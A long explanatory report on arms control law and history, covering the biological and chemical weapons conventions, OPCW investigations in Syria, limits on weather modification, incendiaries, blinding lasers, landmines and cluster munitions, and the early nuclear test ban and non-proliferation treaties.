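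In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that epibatidine had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies responsibility. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, explains without ruling on the accusation that the CWC covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from a frog or a laboratory. Because epibatidine is also a toxin, the BWC may apply as well.

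The criterion covers substances invented after the treaties were written, while still allowing medical and industrial uses. Violations are hard to prove because an inspector who finds a substance has to work out what it was intended for. Quantity is weaker evidence of intent for biological agents than for industrial chemicals, because a small, legitimate sample of microbes can grow into a large batch within days.

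### The Soviet programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three depositary governments, was expanding its own germ-weapons programme at about the time it signed the treaty. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that secretly developed weapons alongside its public work on vaccines and medicines. Its scientists worked on diseases such as anthrax and plague, and tried to produce antibiotic-resistant strains. By the 1980s the whole programme, including laboratories run by the Ministry of Defence, employed tens of thousands of people. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

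In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States raised the outbreak under the BWC's consultation clause and received the same explanation. The BWC had no inspectors. A party could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, a weakness that Lederberg had pointed out in 1972. An earlier British draft would have sent complaints to the UN Secretary-General for investigation, which no single state could have blocked so easily.

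Other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

Russia then accepted American help at Biopreparat's sites, but the Ministry of Defence refused Western requests to visit its own biological facilities, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The Norm against Biological Weapons*. The American programme destroyed the Stepnogorsk plant, cleaned up much of a test site in the Aral Sea and paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

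Biopreparat is the clearest case of a state breaking a possession ban that nobody could verify. While the Soviet programme grew, the United States converted its weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff to open research. Nixon had renounced the weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty was not the main reason for this imbalance. The ban made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave the Soviet government a reason to hide it and left later Russian governments to answer for it, but the work continued for nearly two decades.

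### Thirty years of talks about checking

Inspectors might have missed Biopreparat, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. Lederberg had doubted that any country would accept inspections intrusive enough to monitor all its microbiology, and suggested joint medical research as a better way to find out what foreign laboratories were doing. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than an ordinary treaty would give them, but Iraq still did not admit to having made germ weapons until 1995. The Arms Control Association says that Iraq's programme and the attempts of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to make biological weapons showed that the convention needed strengthening.

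The parties agreed in 1994 to negotiate a protocol on compliance. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would visit some of the declared facilities and investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. American officials argued that visits would expose commercial secrets and defensive work without catching a determined cheat. Supporters thought that declarations and visits would at least force a cheating government to keep its cover story consistent and make a large programme harder to hide. Both arguments have some force, because the protocol could have made cheating harder without reliably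 detecting it. Other governments also objected, some over export controls, so the text might have failed anyway. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke off without a final declaration.

Serious talks on verification resumed only in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a working group. The group has concentrated on plans for two more modest bodies, one to follow developments in science and technology and the other to promote international cooperation. Its draft text on verification mostly describes what future discussions might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie, says that negotiators had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text after the August 2026 session. The remaining disputes included the wording on transfer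 restrictions, and the group works by consensus.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates were privately asking whether a different forum would be better, and suggests the 1925 Protocol as an obvious choice. Investigations of alleged use would fit under it, and it contains no promise of technical cooperation to bargain over. This would mean returning to a century-old use ban because the possession ban had proved too hard to strengthen. When the working group met again on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

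### How the chemical convention works

The chemical negotiators, by contrast, did not conclude a treaty until they had agreed on inspections. Agreement became possible in 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections on its own territory. Another obstacle was that the United States wanted to keep some gas for retaliation. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand and promised to give up any use of chemical weapons, including in reply to a chemical attack, once the convention took effect. States signed the convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

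Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans use, possession and transfer. The prohibitions apply "under any circumstances", which rules out the no-first-use reservations that many states had attached to the Geneva Protocol. Parties may not help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids. They must destroy their own chemical weapons and production plants, along with any chemical weapons they abandoned on another party's territory. Japan, for example, must destroy the chemical shells its army left in China.

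Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its weapons and any plant that has produced them since 1946. Inspectors then check the declaration, seal the stores and monitor the destruction. The three schedules of chemicals guide the reporting and inspection of civilian sites, but a chemical can count as a weapon without being on them. Chlorine is on none of them because the world uses vast quantities of it to treat water and make plastics. A state can therefore hold chlorine without declaring it under the schedules, but it breaks the convention if it intends to use the gas to kill.

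The convention also required states to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. States could ask for up to five more years. Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total.

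The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 for destroying their stocks. They had trouble with money and safety, and Americans living near the storage sites fought plans to burn the agents. The OPCW's former director-general, Uzumcu (2024), recalls that the convention gave no legal basis for another extension. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the parties to the convention let the two countries continue destruction past the deadline in return for extra transparency. The parties could have treated the delay as a violation, but both countries were destroying their stocks under inspection, and a confrontation would have done little to speed this up.

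Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. This confirmation did not cover undeclared weapons. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the convention, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. Syria, which had joined, had hidden part of its arsenal.

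### Tear gas: lawful to own, forbidden in war

The CWC's exception for police tear gas is part of a separate rule on riot control agents. These are chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. States may hold them for law enforcement but may not use them "as a method of warfare". They must tell the OPCW which of these chemicals they hold, but not the quantities.

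This rule settled much of the argument left over from Vietnam, but it did not define "method of warfare", and the United States has kept the defensive exceptions that the Ford administration set out. The exemption for law enforcement has also caused trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. In 2021 the parties decided by vote, over Russian opposition, that spraying chemicals of this kind, which act on the central nervous system, was inconsistent with law enforcement.

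Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons in the war. In March 2026, Arias told the Executive Council that OPCW teams that visited Ukraine at its request had confirmed the tear gas CS in several samples from the front. Such samples can show that someone used tear gas in the fighting, which the convention forbids, but the OPCW had no mandate to identify who used it. Inspecting stockpiles would not help much either, because both countries can legally own the gas.

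### Attacks since 1997 and how they came to light

The worst chemical attack since the CWC took effect happened in Syria, which was a party to the 1925 Protocol but had not yet joined the CWC. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. UN investigators who were already in Syria to look into earlier allegations confirmed the use of sarin from blood samples, soil and rocket fragments. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the CWC the following month, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let other countries remove them for destruction.

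The attacks continued, with the Syrian government using sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The extremist group Islamic State also used mustard gas. The OPCW's investigators relied on interviews, samples, videos and munition fragments, often without access to the site. At first the OPCW could only establish whether an attack had taken place. A joint OPCW-UN team then assigned responsibility until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the parties voted to give the OPCW its own team to identify perpetrators in Syria.

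That team's January 2026 report on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 shows what attribution involves. After investigating for 22 months, the team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder onto a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. The new Syrian government, which had replaced the Assad regime in December 2024, gave the investigators access and original documents.

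Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the beginning. They recorded 26 issues with it and resolved only 7. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria declared. Under Assad, inspectors could show that the declaration was inconsistent but could not find what it left out. The new authorities handed over tens of thousands of pages of records and let inspectors question former weapons experts. Even then, 75 suspicious cylinders disappeared from a military base before a visit in January 2026. Syrian officials said that somebody had destroyed them at a scrapyard.

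In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and UN Geneva (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June to include empty munitions, another production plant and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that by November they had also found suspected production equipment. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

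Attackers have also used nerve agents against individuals. In 2017 VX killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury, England, after contact with an agent from the Novichok family. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, from nearby Amesbury, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The schedules did not list Novichok agents at the time, though the general purpose criterion already made them chemical weapons. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

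Routine factory inspections did not uncover any of these attacks. The evidence came from patients, blood tests and contaminated ground, and the largest discovery of hidden weapons came only after a change of government. The inspections are still useful because they make it harder to divert chemicals from industry, and they gave the OPCW its long list of contradictions in Syria's account. The convention also allows challenge inspections, a stronger tool, but no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even over Syria.

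Outside Syria, the OPCW depends heavily on requests from governments. In March 2026, Arias called the allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work and had no authority to act on its own initiative.

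## Use limits that stayed narrow and use limits that grew: weather modification, incendiaries, lasers and landmines

Gas and germ weapons are unusual because states eventually banned both their use and their possession. Between 1977 and 1995, governments agreed to limit the use of weather modification, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and landmines, but left armies free to develop and keep them. Of the four, only landmines were later subject to a ban on possession.

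### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 American bombing had failed to stop North Vietnam from moving troops and supplies through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and Pentagon scientists suggested using cloud seeding to make it rain. In this technique, aircraft release particles, usually of silver iodide, into clouds whose water is still liquid below its normal freezing point. The water freezes around the particles, and the crystals grow until they fall, melting on the way down. Farmers and water authorities also use it against drought.

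Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, which draws on a classified Senate hearing of March 1974, explains that the planners wanted the rain to soften roads, set off landslides, wash out river crossings and keep the ground saturated for longer than usual. A trial began over southern Laos in October 1966. Intelligence briefers assured officials that the added rain would cause civilians little or no extra hardship.

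The full campaign ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost $21.6 million. According to Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*, the former defence secretary Melvin Laird admitted to it in January 1974 after official denials, and the Pentagon estimated that rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average. Monsoon rain varies a good deal anyway, so this figure doesn't establish how much the aircraft contributed. *A Sleeping Giant*, a 2024 legal study by Jarose, describes the results of the trials as negligible. Senators were alarmed by the prospect of larger changes to the weather later.

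According to FAS, the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification in July 1972, even if it later became feasible, and the Senate called for a treaty in 1973. Jarose cites internal papers in which American officials accepted that weather modification had limited military uses and that giving up the research would be no great loss. The Defense Department was much more reluctant to give up other ways of damaging an enemy's environment. In July 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States could not agree to a total ban.

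The two governments agreed that month to hold talks, but the Soviet Union then surprised the Americans by taking a much broader draft to the United Nations. The draft would have barred its parties from developing ways of influencing the environment for military purposes or preparing to use them. The forbidden acts included old methods such as flooding land and burning vegetation.

In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left out these familiar methods. The final treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), bans use and doesn't mention development. The UN General Assembly approved it in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and it took effect in October 1978. It is unclear how the two governments reached their compromise, but Kissinger had already ruled out anything as broad as the earlier Soviet draft.

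### What ENMOD leaves lawful

ENMOD covers any technique for changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Under Article I, reproduced in FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, parties may not make hostile use of such a technique to harm another party if it has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators agreed on what these words mean:

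- "widespread" effects cover an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres;
- "long-lasting" effects continue for months, or about a season;
- "severe" effects seriously or significantly disrupt or harm people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

An attack has to meet only one of these conditions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has a similar rule on environmental damage, but it covers only damage that is widespread, long-term and severe.

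The negotiators also listed phenomena, such as earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in rainfall, that it would always be illegal to cause with these techniques in order to harm another party. A Dutch delegate looked for hostile acts that the convention would still permit and found only small ones, such as making or clearing fog, or diverting a creek near a border. Another American cloud-seeding campaign would therefore probably be illegal if it changed the rainfall. If it didn't, there might be no effect for the convention to prohibit.

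ENMOD lets a state research, build, test and store weather-modification equipment as long as it doesn't use it to attack. Article III protects peaceful uses and gives parties a right to exchange scientific information about them. A ban on the equipment would have been hard to reconcile with that article, because the same aircraft can seed clouds over a reservoir or over an enemy's road. In 2020 China announced plans to extend its rain- and snow-making to an area of 5.5 million square kilometres, which ENMOD does not prevent. The convention also doesn't protect states that haven't joined, and only 78 have.

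*Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that some governments tried to clarify or remove the threshold during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but never reached consensus. In 1992, the parties agreed that ENMOD covers herbicides if their use meets the other conditions. They haven't held a review conference since. ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) records that the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another one, and fewer than ten said yes.

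Lawyers still disagree about how much ENMOD covers. After Iraq destroyed oil wells during the 1991 Gulf War, the legal scholar Laura Edgerton concluded that the convention did not apply, because Iraq had not been trying to change the climate. Jarose argues that the convention also covers simple methods, as long as the attacker means to change the environment. On that view, Russia probably broke the convention if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in 2023. The negotiating record supports Jarose's reading, since American and Soviet delegates acknowledged that some existing methods would fall under the ban. But complaints under the convention go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

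No state is known to have repeated the kind of wartime weather modification used over Laos. ENMOD is only a small part of the reason, because the weapon its parties gave up had barely worked.

### Incendiary weapons: limits on where armies may use them

Incendiary weapons had already killed a great many people when states began to negotiate over them. American napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin, had become one of the most hated weapons of the Vietnam War. Sweden and several other neutral and non-aligned states wanted the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions to prohibit specific conventional weapons. According to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, the major powers blocked this, and separate talks then produced the CCW in 1980.

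The CCW's Protocol III covers munitions primarily designed to set fire to objects or burn people. It forbids attacking civilians with them, which was already illegal with any weapon. Its main addition is a ban on dropping incendiaries from aircraft onto a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Armies may fire them at such a target from the ground if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions. The protocol also forbids using incendiaries to set fire to forests unless the trees hide enemy forces or are themselves a military objective.

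The protocol gives soldiers no specific protection. An army can drop napalm on enemy troops in open country, subject only to the general rules of IHL, and the protocol doesn't restrict making, stockpiling or selling napalm. Its distinction between air and ground attack has little to do with the severity of the injuries, since incendiary artillery shells can burn people as badly as bombs do. The distinction probably owes more to the firebombing of cities in the Second World War and to the air war in Vietnam.

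The definition also leaves out munitions whose incendiary effect is incidental, such as flares and smoke shells. White phosphorus catches fire in air and can burn through flesh to the bone, but armies also use it to make smoke. American forces fired it at insurgents in Fallujah in 2004, and Israel fired it over Gaza in 2008–09. Because the protocol defines incendiary weapons by what they are primarily designed to do, a government can argue that a white phosphorus shell is a smoke shell even when it burns people.

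When the United States joined the protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiaries against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would do less harm than other weapons. Burning a store of germ weapons, for example, might be safer than blowing it up. Syria never joined, and its government dropped incendiary bombs on towns during the civil war. For years, campaigners have asked for a broader definition of incendiary weapons and an end to the distinction between air and ground attacks. An amendment needs consensus, Russia has opposed even formal discussion of one, and the text has not changed since 1980.

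### Blinding lasers: a ban on use and sale

By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing lasers that could attack eyes. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can blind a person from far away. Sweden and the ICRC pressed for a ban. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Defense Department announced it would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted CCW Protocol IV the following month, before any army had blinded soldiers with lasers on a large scale.

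Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. Parties may not transfer these weapons to any state or armed group, but the protocol doesn't prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling them. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is roughly the point at which a person using both eyes must stand 20 feet away to read what others can read at 200.

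The protocol does not cover production partly because it was negotiated under the CCW, whose full title refers to restrictions on the "use" of weapons, and where negotiators needed consensus. A credible ban on production would also have been much harder to verify. A blinding laser and a rangefinder can contain similar light sources and lenses, so inspectors would have had to examine the sighting equipment of tanks and aircraft, which armies keep secret. A transfer ban avoids some of this difficulty because sellers have to describe their products, and a description that advertises damage to enemy eyes is good evidence of what the designers intended.

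The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so ordinary military lasers remain legal. A rangefinder, which measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, may blind somebody who looks into it at close range. But it isn't designed to do that, and the protocol excludes blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use. Parties must still take all feasible precautions against such injuries, including training their troops. Many newer rangefinders are safer because they use a wavelength that the front of the eye mostly absorbs, so little of the light reaches the retina.

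A dazzler is closer to a banned blinding weapon. It shines bright light into a person's eyes to warn or disorient them, for example when a driver approaches a checkpoint too fast, and it is lawful as long as its designers meant the effect to be temporary. But the dose depends on distance, so a beam that dazzles at 300 metres may injure at 10. Several American soldiers in Iraq suffered eye injuries from their own side's dazzlers. A lawyer deciding whether a device is really a blinding weapon would have to look at its power at the expected range, its wavelength, its test records and the instructions given to troops.

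Unlike the general purpose criterion, this test depends on how engineers designed a device, not on what its holder intends to do with it. A soldier who deliberately blinded prisoners with a rangefinder would commit a war crime, but wouldn't be using a weapon that the protocol bans. The protocol also covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so an army may aim a laser at an enemy's gunsight even though this could blind the soldier looking through it.

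The American programme most affected by the protocol was the Army's Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device. The Army described it as a way to find and disable enemy optics, while critics said it would blind anyone looking through them. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in October 1995, although it might have been able to argue that the protocol's exception for optics made the device legal. Work on dazzlers and lasers for use against sensors continued.

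In 1995 China's state arms company, Norinco, was already selling a blinding laser, the ZM-87. It displayed the laser at arms fairs and advertised that it could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. China joined Protocol IV in 1998, and production reportedly ended around 2000, after Norinco had made about two dozen. Chinese firms went on to make dazzlers.

Both decisions went further than the protocol required, since either country could lawfully have built and stored blinding lasers. In China's case, the transfer ban may have mattered more than the lack of a production ban, because it removed the export market for a weapon that Norinco was advertising abroad. Timing also helped, because the ban came before armies had large stocks of these weapons or had trained many troops to use them. Armies also had a lawful alternative in lasers that attack sensors.

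### Landmines: from rules on laying them to a full ban

Armies already had tens of millions of anti-personnel mines when they first agreed to limit them. The original CCW Protocol II of 1980 prohibited indiscriminate use and required armies to record the location of certain minefields. Armies that scattered mines from aircraft or artillery had to either record where they fell or use mines that would stop working once they no longer served a military purpose. The protocol largely left out civil wars, in which many of the mines killing farmers in Angola and Cambodia had been laid.

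The 1996 amendment extended the rules to civil wars. It required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find, equivalent to eight grams of iron. At least 90 per cent of those scattered from a distance had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism had to disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. Armies could still lay long-lasting mines by hand, but only in areas they fenced, marked and watched. The amendment also banned the transfer of mines whose use it prohibited. States could postpone some technical requirements for nine years.

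These rules required armies to maintain a minefield for as long as it existed. But a retreating army was unlikely to guard the fences around its minefields, and mines stay armed after the soldiers who laid them leave. Campaigners had sought a complete ban since 1992. In September 1997, the states in Canada's talks outside the CCW agreed on one in Oslo. The United States took part in the Oslo talks but refused to sign, partly because the other governments would not make an exception for Korea.

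The Mine Ban Treaty took effect in March 1999. Parties must immediately stop using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by campaigners. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mined areas they control. The treaty allows no reservations, so a party cannot keep the right to lay mines if an enemy does so first.

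The treaty covers only mines set off by a person's presence, nearness or touch. Mines designed for vehicles remain lawful, as do charges that a soldier fires by remote control. This definition is easier to apply than the one for blinding lasers. Anti-personnel mines have no civilian use, so a ban on making them doesn't require inspecting a civilian industry. The treaty does not restrict the explosives and plastics inside them, which are common industrial goods.

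By late 2025, 94 parties had finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. Greece and Ukraine still had mines after missing their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 respectively. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process stopped in 2025.

Most of the largest military powers have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States are all outside it, and DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) says that states still hold millions of mines. Landmine Monitor lists twelve countries that make anti-personnel mines or have not ruled out making them, and describes India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as likely to be actively producing or developing them. The United States suspended exports of these mines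 in 1992 but announced two transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024.

### Mines kept for training

Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets parties keep some anti-personnel mines to develop and teach methods of detecting, clearing and destroying mines. Deminers need to know how real mines behave, much as makers of gas masks need real gas. The treaty sets no numerical maximum, but parties may keep only the minimum number "absolutely necessary" for these purposes. Several delegations at the Oslo talks understood this to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

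In 2025, 62 parties were keeping mines under this clause. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 had more than 1,000 each. Some governments have decided they need none, and Angola disposed of its last 511 in 2024.

The numbers of retained mines are too small to serve as a reserve for war, though a limit this vague could in principle let a state hide one. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, so its retained mines would have provided about nine per kilometre. Keeping them may help an army preserve some knowledge of how mines work, but it would still have to buy or make a new stock to mine a border.

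### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like landmines. The demining charity MAG (2026) notes that the Mine Ban Treaty inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. States again negotiated outside the CCW, and the convention bans use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer together. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks, with possible extensions, and may keep a limited number of munitions for training and for developing countermeasures.

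The negotiators excluded some advanced weapons from the ban. A munition is exempt if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or deactivate itself. The exemption allowed several European armies to keep shells that search for tanks.

About 110 states belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. By the end of 2023, the parties that had declared stocks had destroyed all of them, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. The convention allows parties to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, a provision that NATO members in particular wanted.

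In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. According to Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, states met to discuss the convention in autumn 2026 in Laos, where people are still clearing cluster bombs that American aircraft dropped during the Vietnam War.

### Leaving the mine ban under threat of war

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 25 years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

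All five countries are next to or near Russia. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their governments as citing the "security situation in our region". In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, Finland said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had reassessed its defence needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine. Mines are a cheap way for a small army to slow infantry along a long border. Russia was never bound by the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

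Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. A withdrawal from the treaty normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful. It also found growing signs that Ukrainian forces were laying anti-personnel mines, and evidence from social media that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making them.

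The wartime rule was meant to keep states from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines. It kept Ukraine legally bound but does not seem to have stopped the use of mines. It also gave countries still at peace a reason to leave early, because waiting for an invasion would have left it too late. A ban on possession adds to the pressure to leave. Under a use ban like the 1925 Geneva Protocol, with a no-first-use reservation, Finland could have kept its old mines in storage and remained a party.

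But such a rule would also have left more than 55 million mines in depots. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million while they were parties, so they left the treaty without those stocks. By mid-2025 officials in Finland and Lithuania were planning to start production. Having to start again could be a serious obstacle for a weapon that takes years to develop, but it is a much smaller one for landmines, which are simple enough for armed groups to make themselves. Improvised mines caused at least 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than factory-made anti-personnel mines did.

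It is too early to say how many people the withdrawals will harm. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot explain that increase, because the first took effect only in the last days of the year. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had the most casualties, followed by Syria, as civilians returned to mined areas after the Assad government fell.

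Norway borders Russia too, but it has stayed in the treaty. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) counts 162 members after the five withdrawals, including three that joined recently. Lebanon, one of those three, has fought repeated wars with Israel, which is outside the treaty, and still has many old minefields to clear.

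## Restricting tests and possession before use: nuclear and anti-satellite weapons

With nuclear weapons, states worked in the opposite order. They restricted tests in 1963 and the spread of the weapons to new countries in 1968, but did not adopt a global treaty against use until 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

### The 1961 declaration against use

States did try to ban the use of nuclear weapons first. On 24 November 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that any state using them would break the UN Charter and commit "a crime against mankind and civilization". The sponsors were Ethiopia, which Italy had attacked with mustard gas in the 1930s, and eleven other African and Asian states. Their text cited the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a precedent and asked the Secretary-General to consult governments about a conference to sign a treaty. The voting record in the UN General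 Assembly's *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (1961) lists 55 states in favour, 20 against and 26 abstaining. The declaration was not binding, and the conference never took place.

The minutes of the UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961) show why Western governments objected. Canada's delegate, Burns, said that armies had broken every earlier declaration against a specific weapon. The American delegate, Dean, argued that the text offered no safeguards against a state that ignored it, and that the Charter allows self-defence without saying which weapons a victim may use. Dean also accused the Soviet Union of voting for a ban it openly intended to disregard.

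NATO's military plans gave its members another reason to refuse. The alliance expected to be outnumbered in Europe and threatened to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, even if the invaders used only conventional ones. Even a no-first-use promise like the 1925 Protocol would have ruled out that threat.

Dean proposed restricting tests and possession instead, and quoted an American disarmament programme under which nuclear powers would not give their weapons to other states and other states would not make them. The Assembly supported both ideas that autumn in separate resolutions on testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons. Both ideas led to treaties within seven years.

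### The partial test ban of 1963

Open-air nuclear tests harmed people far from the test site. Dean told the Assembly that winds could carry fallout to any continent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and, by Dean's count, carried out about fifty tests in three months. The United States then refused another pause without inspections.

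The main difficulty was underground testing, because the seismic instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The negotiators avoided the disagreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty has no inspectors, since its parties could detect most violations from outside with aircraft, satellites and other instruments. President Kennedy assured the Senate that it did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies.

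The three original parties moved their tests underground and carried out well over a thousand more. France and China refused to join, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of new warheads.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has different rules for nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may keep their own nuclear weapons but may not transfer them to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

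The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from making them. It also bars these states from making nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, because a device for digging a canal could also destroy a city. In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

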